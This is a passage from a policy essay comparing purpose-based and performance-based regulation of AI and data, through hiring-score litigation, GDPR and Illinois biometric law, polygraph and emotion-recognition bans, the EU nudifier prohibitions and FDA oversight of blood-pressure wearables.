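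In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also says the platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. ZwillGen thinks the source of the data could matter, because a court may see the software as an internal scoring tool if most of the data comes from the employer. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument if they can show that Eightfold adds information from elsewhere, because the employer would then be buying a file on the applicant as well as a score.

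TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that old consumer reporting laws are the wrong tool and that legislators should settle the matter. But in 1970 Congress defined a report by its use, so the Act can cover language models even though nobody foresaw them. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case quote a warning from the 1970 debates that a "stolid and unthinking machine" could make a person unemployable.

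If the plaintiffs win on coverage, the accuracy duty applies to Eightfold. An applicant could then challenge a wrong employment history, but it is less clear what would make a score of 2 out of 5 inaccurate. The employer rejected the applicant, so nobody will learn how well that person would have done the job. In a separate case over wrong credit scores, Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the accuracy duty as not covering scores. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge let the FCRA claim proceed and distinguished Equifax's precedents, which concerned correctly reported scores that were merely misleading. An expert can check a credit score by recalculating it, since the formula is published or at least fixed, but recalculating a match score would show only that Eightfold's software had followed its own method.

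The case moved to a federal court in Northern California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The financial risk depends largely on whether any violation was wilful. If it was, statutory damages for 100,000 applicants would be $10 million to $100 million. But under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Safeco v. Burr*, a company that followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the Act did not violate it wilfully. No court has settled how the Act applies to AI scores, so Eightfold can argue that its reading was reasonable.

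FindLaw reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance in 2024 that algorithmic scores for hiring could be consumer reports, and rescinded it in May 2025. Epstein Becker Green points out that the rescission did not change the statute.

The Bureau also dropped a broader December 2024 proposal on data brokers. Brokers can sell financial details for marketing and avoid the FCRA by telling customers not to use them for credit or hiring. The proposal would have limited such sales, according to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025). It would have treated a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income level as a consumer report almost regardless of the buyer's stated purpose. The Bureau explained in its May 15 withdrawal notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), that the proposal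 no longer matched its reading of the FCRA or its policy aims, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority.

Even under the existing Act, a disclaimer doesn't always protect a broker. Spokeo compiled online profiles of people and marketed them to recruiters, but later changed its terms to forbid such use. The FTC alleged that Spokeo had been acting as a consumer reporting agency and had done nothing to make sure its existing customers, including those who had signed up through its page for recruiters, stopped using the profiles for hiring. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the allegations in 2012.

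### Data used to identify and data capable of identifying

Some privacy rules apply only to data that can identify a person, so using them requires finding out whether the data can identify someone. For biometric data, the GDPR considers both capability and purpose. Article 4(14) defines biometric data partly by capability, as data that come from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour and "allow or confirm" unique identification. Article 9 gives special protection to biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

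Suppose a shop's cameras estimate each customer's age and sex to choose which advertisement to show. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, Article 9 does not apply if the system only sorts people into groups and creates no template for recognising them. If the shop creates face templates to recognise returning customers, Article 9 applies, even if the shop never learns their names.

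Illinois has a similar pair of definitions in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data. The law covers "biometric identifiers", a list that includes fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and "biometric information", which is based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action by users over software that suggested names for people in photographs.

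In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law covers only data that can identify a person, even for the items the statute lists. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers, which the company called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users who had switched the feature on. Zellmer had no stored template to match. The company could not turn the numbers back into a face, and it kept them for a fraction of a second. The court ruled against Zellmer because his face signatures could not identify him.

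This reading works like a capability threshold, because a company has duties only if its data can identify people. The company therefore benefits from showing that its data can't, and it also knows the most about its own system. Zellmer lost without a trial because he had not produced evidence that created a real dispute about how the software worked.

Whether data can identify someone also depends on what other data and software are available. The same string of numbers could have identified Zellmer if Facebook had held a template of him, and better software may one day identify people from data that are anonymous now. A rule about use avoids having to predict this, but it lets a company stockpile templates for another stated purpose until it wants to identify people. A regulator would then have to detect the change of purpose. Under the Illinois law, a company that can identify people from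 its templates needs consent when it collects them.

### Where purpose limitation fails

An organisation can comply easily if it describes its purpose so broadly that almost any use fits. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities warned that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. The French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in 2019, partly because the company had described its purposes too generally for users to understand. The CNIL relied on the GDPR's rules on transparency and consent, since a reader can judge whether a notice is vague without tracing how the company used the data.

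Purposes can also drift through a series of uses that each look close to the last. A company might collect phone numbers for account security, then use them to detect fraud, then to link a person's accounts, and finally to target advertisements. The GDPR requires companies to compare each new use with the original purpose, which should stop this, but only if somebody still has a record of that purpose and checks it.

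Twitter also used security data for advertising. Between 2013 and 2019, more than 140 million users gave it phone numbers or email addresses to protect their accounts, and it let advertisers use them to target people. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of deception. The government could compare what Twitter had told users with what it sold to advertisers, but would have had a much weaker case if Twitter had asked for the contact details "to improve our services".

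Enforcement is often weak even when the breach is clear. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition service for police forces. The Italian authority fined it €20 million in 2022, finding among other things that people had not put their pictures online for that purpose. The French authority fined it another €20 million that year and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into whether the company's directors were personally liable, since earlier fines had not changed its conduct. Clearview has no office in the EU whose assets a regulator could easily seize.

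Regulators have also been lenient with public bodies. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the UK regulator found that the trust had broken pre-GDPR data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use. The trust signed an undertaking and paid no fine.

Some critics would abandon purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) quotes several of them, including Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who argue that big data and connected devices will force this. They argue that companies often discover a valuable use for data only after they have it. For example, a company might find that recordings from voice-controlled devices can help predict the speaker's health.

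Biega and Finck disagree, partly because of evidence on data minimisation, a companion principle that organisations should collect no more data than they need. In many systems, extra data improve performance less and less. Simulations suggest that shuffling queries or ratings between user profiles can still leave search engines and recommendation services working well. This evidence weakens the claim that the law makes useful systems impossible, but it is less relevant to purpose limitation, because a company that needs little data may still want to use them for a new purpose.

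They blame the principles' practical difficulties instead on insufficient enforcement, a shortage of concrete guidelines to help engineers turn legal terms into something a computer can check, and conflicts with other GDPR principles, especially fairness. For example, a company that deletes sensitive attributes to protect privacy can no longer check whether its product treats groups equally. Missing data of this kind also weakened New York's bias audits. A strict limit on data can therefore remove the evidence that a performance-based rule needs.

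Engineers cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. Retraining without the data works, but Biega and Finck note that the expense and environmental harm are considerable. US regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy the whole model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its face recognition feature, delete the models it had trained on their pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Deleting the models takes away what the company gained from the data, but the regulator has to know which models the data was used to train.

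### Attaching purposes to trained models

The hospital in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example could avoid the compatibility test. It could anonymise the recordings and give them to the insurer, or train its own model and sell that. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a model's internal numbers usually count as anonymous. The insurer could then run the resulting model on the voices of people who phone its hotline. The GDPR would then apply again, but applicants who want insurance can hardly refuse consent.

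Regulators disagree about when a model is anonymous. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Testers would have to attack a model to find out whether it meets this standard. A purpose-based law would thus depend on a capability test, and the developer would have a reason to commission weak attacks because it gains if they fail.

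Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to remove that dependence with two rules. Under the first, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Under the second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove what the original purposes were and keep to them, even if the data are anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also require developers to register models that others could reuse in high-risk ways.

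The first rule would bar the hospital from selling its model to the insurer, and the second would bar the insurer from training its own model on the anonymised recordings. Neither rule would require anyone to measure how much the model leaks or how well it detects depression. A company that had lost or hidden the history of its data could not lawfully train on that data, so it would gain nothing from destroying records.

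The rules would be hard to enforce against a buyer who lies. The paper describes an insurer that builds the hospital's model into a larger one, so that no diagnosis appears in the output. A model's numbers don't show where they came from, so an inspector would probably need the insurer's internal files or an informant. With registration, the inspector would at least know which models to ask about, though a developer intent on evasion wouldn't register.

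The proposal is also stricter than the GDPR, because it has no equivalent of the compatibility test. Suppose another hospital found that the depression model could help detect Parkinson's disease from speech. If the patients gave their recordings for psychiatric diagnosis, the first rule forbids this use. The broader purpose "medical care", which the proposal gives as an example, would allow it, but an insurer might argue that its wellness programme is medical care too. The proposal therefore moves the old problem of vague purposes from the dataset to the model. Someone would still have to decide how broad a purpose may be, and a list of factors like those in Article 6(4) seems a better way to do that than a single phrase.

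The proposal fits best where one organisation collected the data and told people why. The hospital knows what its consent form promised and can write the same limit into any contract for the model. A company that trains a chatbot on text from across the internet has no such form, since millions of people wrote that text for their own purposes.

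## Banning a use whose accuracy is disputed: lie detectors and emotion recognition

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a real predecessor of the honesty program in the earlier examples. It records a person's pulse, blood pressure and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. Congress argued for two decades about whether it worked, and in 1988 it stopped most private employers from using it on job applicants. The European Union has since banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, whose accuracy scientists also dispute. In both cases legislators acted before the dispute over accuracy was settled.

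### The evidence on the polygraph

In February 1983 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, to judge whether polygraph tests were valid. That year the Reagan administration was planning to test many more federal employees, to trace leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. At the committee's request, OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) covers only validity, not privacy, ethics or constitutional rights.

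The polygraph cannot itself detect a lie, according to *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report. An examiner infers whether a person is lying by comparing their bodily responses to different questions. On the most widely accepted theory, guilty people react more strongly to questions about the crime because they fear detection. On this theory, the machine measures fear, which an innocent suspect may also feel.

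OTA found 24 studies of the usual technique in criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. Ten used real cases and fourteen used simulated ones. The results varied enormously:

| | Real cases: range (average) | Simulated cases: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people the test caught | 70.6–98.6% (86.3%) | 35.4–100% (63.7%) |
| Innocent people the test cleared | 12.5–94.1% (76%) | 32–91% (57.9%) |
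| Innocent people the test called deceptive | 0–75% (19.1%) | 2–50.7% (14.1%) |
| Guilty people the test cleared | 0–29.4% (10.2%) | 0–28.7% (10.4%) |

The averages for guilty people don't add up to 100% because some tests were inconclusive. OTA counted those as failures, while some researchers left them out. Leaving them out raises the share of guilty people caught in the simulated cases from 64% to about 86%, close to the figure for real cases.

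The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that the polygraph detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that could be considered significant. It also found that the evidence did not support an overall measure of the polygraph's validity, because accuracy depended on the examiner, the person tested, the questions and the setting.

The evidence on screening employees was much more limited. OTA found only four relevant studies, and none tested validity for the purposes the administration had proposed. In one, the examiners detected 75% of deceptive answers, but the subjects were students and the questions were unrelated to national security. The CIA said classified research supported its own tests, but OTA did not review that research. OTA concluded that the available research did not establish the polygraph's validity for screening. If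 only one employee in a thousand were leaking, even a test that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 innocent people for each leaker it caught.

People can also try to beat the test, for example with drugs or by tensing their muscles. Research on these methods was limited and conflicting, but OTA noted that the people the government most wanted to catch might also be the best trained to avoid detection.

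### Standards or a ban

Private employers gave far more polygraph tests than the government did. Federal agencies gave about 23,000 in 1982. In March 1987, Representative Pat Williams, who had written a bill to ban private testing, told a House hearing that the polygraph examiners' association put the national total at about two million a year (House Committee on Education and Labor, *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force*, 1987). He said private businesses gave 98% of the tests, about three-quarters of them to job applicants.

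Opponents of the bill wanted regulation instead. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) reports that the American Polygraph Association argued for strict standards for training and testing examiners. Williams answered that the states had already tried this. Nineteen states only licensed examiners or regulated the tests, and Williams thought that employers had taken state regulation as a "seal of approval" and so tested more people. In Texas, one of the nineteen, the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted a total ban, counted about 200 calls to its office a year and 16 complaints to the licensing board, but no suspensions.

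A licence could show that an examiner had completed a course but not how often the examiner's verdicts were right, because nobody had a reliable way to find out. A minimum performance standard would have had the same problem. The association could have cited studies that found accuracy above 90%, and its critics could have cited others that found accuracy close to chance.

Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, but some employers got around the ban by sending applicants across a state line for one. Ten other states let employers ask for a test but not demand it. Another congressman, Stewart McKinney, pointed out that an employee can hardly refuse when the boss asks for a volunteer.

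Later in 1987 the House rejected, by 242 votes to 169, a substitute bill that would have let private testing continue under strict federal guidelines. It then passed the ban by 254 to 158, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban*. The final version passed the House by 251 to 120 and the Senate by 68 to 24, and became the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988.

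The Act stops most private employers from testing job applicants or checking workers at random. It exempts federal, state and local governments, security firms and drug companies. Other employers may still test a worker while investigating a theft or similar loss if they state in writing why they reasonably suspect that person, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants* explains. They may not punish the worker based on the result alone.

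Cross predicted that the Act would eliminate 85% of the tests then given. The prediction is plausible because, if Williams's figures were right, tests of private-sector applicants alone made up about three-quarters of the total.

Workers can sue an employer that makes them take a forbidden test or punishes them for refusing. They don't have to show that the polygraph was wrong about them, so a study supporting its accuracy wouldn't help the employer. The case depends on whether the employer asked for the test, and why.

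The Act defines a lie detector by both the device and its purpose. The definition covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar mechanical or electrical devices that employers use to reach an opinion about a person's honesty. It does not cover written questionnaires, and Cross reports that employers began turning to these, as well as to recorded telephone interviews and closer background checks. The accuracy of the questionnaires, known as integrity tests, was also disputed. OTA reviewed the research in 1990 and found that it neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that they predict dishonesty.

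Lie detector laws may also cover software that scores a video interview for honesty, if it counts as a "similar device". In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant sued under Massachusetts's lie detector law over a video interview that software had analysed. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2024, but the parties later settled, so the question remains open.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

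Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Providers may not sell a system for this purpose, and employers and schools may not use one. Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt.

Recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives two sets of reasons for the ban. The first is that the scientific basis of these systems is open to question, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express one emotion in several ways. The recital also describes the systems as unreliable, unspecific and hard to apply outside the conditions in which they were tested. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, and that the monitoring is intrusive and could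 lead to unfair treatment.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A program could therefore recognise scowls perfectly and still identify anger poorly. Testers would struggle to measure how poorly, because they have no independent record of what a person felt and usually have to rely on that person's own account or an observer's opinion.

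The European Commission announced guidelines on the Act's bans in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). They are not binding, as Germany's regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, but they settle several practical points in the Commission's view:

- The workplace includes recruitment, so the ban protects applicants as well as employees.
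- The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. An employer may still use software that judges the mood of an email from its words.
- A call centre may not track its employees' emotions, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'.
- The medical and safety exception is narrow. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

Because of the last point, a provider cannot sell the same product to employers as a "wellbeing monitor". The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a tired driver, even without the exception.

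It is less certain that the ban covers the honesty program. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "emotions or intentions", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The provider might argue that lying is neither an emotion nor an intention. But if the program detects the fear of being caught, as the polygraph is supposed to, it infers an emotion to reach its verdict. An inspector would therefore need to know something about how the program works, which the ban otherwise makes unnecessary.

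### The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes

A ban on a purpose is harder to write when the tool has many purposes. In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's general chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. In May the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to ban such "nudifier" tools (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, 2026). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

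One prohibition covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both begin with the output, but whether a company breaks them depends on its role:

| Who | What breaks the ban | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer | Using a system in order to make the material | Purpose |
| The provider of a dedicated tool | Intending the system to make the material | Purpose |
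| The provider of any other system | Offering a system that foreseeably and repeatedly can make the material without significant technical changes, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards | Output and safeguards |

A chatbot's provider therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that it never meant its product to undress people in images. This part of the ban is a performance-based rule, because applying it requires testing whether ordinary users can obtain the images and how well the safeguards prevent this. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

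The law sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider and a regulator can disagree about whether the provider's safeguards are sufficient. The provider gains by overstating how well they work, as it would under a minimum performance standard. For example, it could test them only with blunt requests and leave out the disguised ones that determined users try. An independent tester can check by trying disguised requests. For child abuse material, where making a test image could be a crime, the preamble says the law should not stop legitimate testing where national law permits it.

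The part of the ban that depends on purpose is easier to apply to a site that openly offers to undress people in photographs, because its advertising shows what it is for. The site might claim that everyone pictured has consented, but the preamble says such tools should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

Enforcement has not been immediate even where the evidence is clear. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online on the day the bans took effect. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) adds that outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards. A regulator doesn't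 need to verify them when a site advertises undressing people. The difficulty is reaching the owner, as it was with Clearview. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' survival shows that even a simple legal test has to be enforced.

The bans also leave out most individual users. The AI Act does not count a person acting privately as a deployer, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not violate the Act, though they may be breaking criminal law.

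### Two arguments for a ban

Supporters of the polygraph bill made two different arguments, often in the same speech. McKinney called the test inaccurate, unreliable and an intrusion on privacy. OTA's report had set privacy aside, so it could help only with the claim about accuracy. The ACLU wanted to end all polygraph testing on privacy grounds, whatever the error rate. Williams objected that the test made workers prove their innocence. Recital 44 of the AI Act likewise combines doubts about the science with an objection to employers having this power.

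If the honesty program improved until it was almost never wrong, the objection that it does not work would disappear, but the objection to employers reading applicants' faces for signs of dishonesty would remain. It might even grow stronger, because an accurate program would reveal more. One of the polygraph questions McKinney described was whether the person had ever stayed in a motel with a woman, and a perfect machine would make the answer harder to keep private.

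The scope of a ban indicates which argument lawmakers relied on. The EU banned emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. Inaccuracy alone would have given it little reason to stop there, since the software is no better at reading a shopper's face, but the limits make sense if the concern is the power of employers and schools. The scope of the 1988 Act gives more mixed evidence. The Act permits testing suspects in theft investigations, which follows the accuracy evidence, because OTA had found meaningful support for the polygraph only in criminal investigations. Senator Orrin Hatch defended the bill on similar grounds, accepting the polygraph for investigating past events but not as a "crystal ball" for future behaviour.

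Supporters of a ban who argue that the tests are inaccurate are also tempted to overstate the evidence. Senator Edward Kennedy told the Senate that an OTA study had found 25% of examiners' conclusions wrong, but OTA's 1983 report had concluded that the research supported no single figure. Opponents could have rebutted Kennedy's argument with a better study, but not the ACLU's, which did not depend on accuracy.

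### If the tools improve

The most obvious objection to a ban is that it may outlast the evidence behind it. Representative Steve Gunderson, who doubted the polygraph but opposed a complete ban on private testing, told the 1987 hearing that evidence sometimes changes. A ban also makes new evidence less likely, because companies have little reason to pay for research on a product they can't sell.

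The polygraph ban does not seem to have blocked a tool that later proved accurate. Governments could still use and study the test. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence again and concluded that the test was still not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The objection that a ban may block a tool that later becomes accurate is stronger for AI, which improves much faster than the polygraph did.

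Two features of the AI Act reduce the drawbacks of a ban. The Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, so a laboratory may keep improving emotion recognition. It also requires the EU to keep its list of bans under review. So far the EU has added bans without removing any, and a ban that rested only on inaccuracy would be better with a stated test for lifting it. For emotion recognition, such a test would first require a way to know what a person really felt.

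People who support the ban because they object to employers' power can still support it even if the software becomes accurate. But they have to explain why an employer may interview applicants, check their references and watch them work, yet may not use a machine that judges them more accurately. One answer is that applicants can choose what to say in an interview but can't easily control their pulse or small facial movements. Some applicants would still prefer an accurate machine to a prejudiced interviewer, and a ban takes that choice away from them.

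### Exemptions without better evidence

Another objection is that lawmakers ban a tool in one place and allow it in another where the evidence for it is no better. Gunderson saw "hypocrisy" in banning private polygraph tests while leaving the government free to use them. The charge is stronger than he made it. OTA had been asked about the government's own tests, and it had doubts about using them to screen federal employees with access to secrets. Congress then banned most private employers from screening with polygraphs but exempted the government.

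McKinney, defending the exemption for government testing, thought a total ban politically impossible and said that government testing had a different purpose. Congress also reasoned that court rulings already protected public employees. That is a sensible answer to concerns about workers' rights, but it does not make the test more accurate. The National Security Agency had told OTA that it cared most about what people disclosed before and after the test, not about the verdict. A shop owner could say the same about employees who confess to theft, but Congress did not accept that as a reason to let shops screen applicants.

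Security firms and drug companies are exempt because the stakes are higher, as a dishonest guard can do great damage. But a test that misses a liar also does more harm in these jobs, a danger OTA had warned about. An employer that trusts a passed test may relax its other checks.

The EU's medical exception is easier to defend than its safety exception. A therapist uses emotion recognition to help a patient, unlike an employer deciding whom to hire, and medical device law can require evidence that the product works. The case for the safety exception depends more on how strictly regulators interpret it.

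The Act is harder to defend where the state uses similar tools. It classes AI polygraphs for police and border officials as high-risk, which allows their use subject to extra duties. An asylum seeker has even less power to refuse a test than a job applicant, and the evidence that these tools work is no stronger at a border than in an office. Governments can answer that public safety justifies a tool that hiring does not, but only if the tool is accurate enough to help protect the public.

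## Medical devices: intended use first, performance second

Someone would have to check the accuracy of an AI polygraph used at the border. Medical device regulators have done this kind of check for decades. They first use the maker's intended use to decide whether a product is a medical device and how strictly to regulate it, and then they check its performance. Companies and regulators dispute both steps.

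### A wrist band's route to market

Suppose a company makes a wristband with a light sensor that detects changes in blood flow under the skin, and AI software that uses the signal to estimate sleep, pulse and blood pressure. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the band is a medical device, which the statute defines as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The band may fall outside this definition if the company sells it to help runners plan their training, but it is a device if the company sells it to detect high blood pressure, even with the same sensor, software and accuracy.

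The company cannot settle a product's intended use with a disclaimer. Section 801.4 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), bases intended use on the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label. The FDA may infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. According to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), the agency explained in 2021 that it had long treated design as relevant evidence. The FDA could therefore argue that a band displaying a red warning zone for high blood pressure is intended for medical use, even if its box is labeled "not for medical use".

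A device's intended use and risk determine its class. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, and makers can sell most of them without FDA review. Class II includes blood pressure monitors. Class III includes pacemakers, and their makers need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. Before selling the device, the maker notifies the FDA and compares it with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The band must have the same intended use as its predicate. Because it uses a light sensor instead of an inflatable cuff, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and supply data showing that the band is as safe and effective as the older device. A new device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, but the maker of a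 lower-risk device can ask the FDA to create a new category for it.

The 510(k) comparison is a minimum performance standard set by an older product, called the predicate. The company chooses the predicate, so it gains by picking a weak one as well as by overstating its own results. For blood pressure, at least, anyone with a cuff can check the figures. The international standard for cuff monitors, which the FDA recognises, requires tests on at least 85 people, with an average error of no more than 5 millimetres of mercury and a standard deviation of no more than 8. Wrist bands are harder to test because many need a cuff reading for calibration. Software that repeated that reading all day could score well on people sitting still, so a fair test must include changes in blood pressure.

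A cleared product can still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that searches 30 days of light-sensor data for signs of high blood pressure and notifies some wearers. In Apple's validation study, its sensitivity was about 41% and its specificity about 92%. If 200 of 1,000 wearers had undiagnosed high blood pressure, the watch would notify 82 of them, miss 118, and notify 64 people without the condition. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for people who would never have tested themselves, since anyone who gets a notification can check it with a cuff. But wearers who get no notification may wrongly conclude that their blood pressure is normal.

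The maker of AI software can ask the FDA to clear a plan for future updates together with the device, and can then make those updates without a new 510(k). After clearance, every device maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. These reports only cover failures that somebody notices. If a band shows a normal reading for a wearer who has high blood pressure, the stroke may come years later, and nobody would think to report the band.

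### WHOOP and the wellness exception

WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, disputed the first step with the FDA for almost a year over Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP offered it on a new band called the MG, short for "medical grade", according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The company had no FDA clearance for the feature and argued that the feature didn't need any. The statute excludes software that is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

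The FDA rejected this argument on July 14, 2025. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), the FDA reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to give one is a device. It had cleared other monitors whose labels mentioned neither condition. It also cited WHOOP's marketing, which linked higher blood pressure to poor sleep, and a gauge that coloured the readings green, yellow and orange. WHOOP had published disclaimers, but the FDA thought the design outweighed them. The FDA also had evidence that people with high blood pressure were using the feature to monitor their condition.

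The FDA's conclusion had little to do with accuracy. The agency said a falsely low reading could lead a person to skip treatment or a doctor to dismiss a high reading at the clinic as nerves, but it did not allege that WHOOP's readings were false. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* (2026) reports that WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, compared the results with clinical readings, and pointed out that the FDA had not questioned its accuracy. The FDA's main objection was that WHOOP had skipped the review in which the agency examines accuracy data, so better data would not have answered it.

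WHOOP refused to switch the feature off. Some lawyers also thought the FDA had gone too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the agency's approach aggressive and noted that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

On January 6, 2026 the FDA revised its policy. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, and these may now include sensors that estimate blood pressure. The main conditions are that:

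- the product does not pierce the skin or use a technology that could endanger people without specific controls
- the maker does not intend it for diagnosing or managing a disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device
- it does not prompt the wearer to take a specific medical step
- the maker has validated any values that look like those doctors use

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles WHOOP's product. The example is a wrist-worn band for assessing activity and recovery that measures blood pressure with a light sensor. The policy covers the band if its blood pressure values are validated.

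WHOOP changed its product and labelling, and on June 17, 2026 the FDA closed the case. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature, citing both WHOOP's changes and the new policy. It didn't describe the changes, so an outsider can't tell how much each factor mattered. It also didn't concede that the feature had never been a device.

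The requirement that values be validated is a small performance-based rule inside a purpose-based exception. The FDA sets no maximum error, accepts the manufacturer's own tests as validation, and does not review those tests before sale. It warns that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. The policy also lifts the duty to report injuries and malfunctions, so an inaccurate sensor may attract no attention until a customer or researcher compares the band's readings with a cuff's.

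Under the policy, a product also loses the exception if its maker claims clinical accuracy or calls it "medical grade". The maker must still make sure that the readings reflect clinical values, even though it may not advertise this. This rule lets the FDA easily prove some misdeclared purposes by reading the advertisements. But a company that avoids these claims in its advertising can still sell to customers who want to monitor a disease.

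Two products with similar sensors now face different rules because their intended uses differ. The Apple Watch feature only notifies wearers of possible high blood pressure, without giving a reading, but it needed clearance because it names a disease. A wellness band may show the reading without clearance if it does not name the disease, although a wearer who sees 150 over 95 can look up what it means in a few seconds.

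### The European answer in Brain Products v. BioSemi

In November 2012, the EU Court of Justice considered whether the ability to measure the body is enough to make a product a medical device. BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because ActiveTwo lacked the certification that medical devices need. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use.

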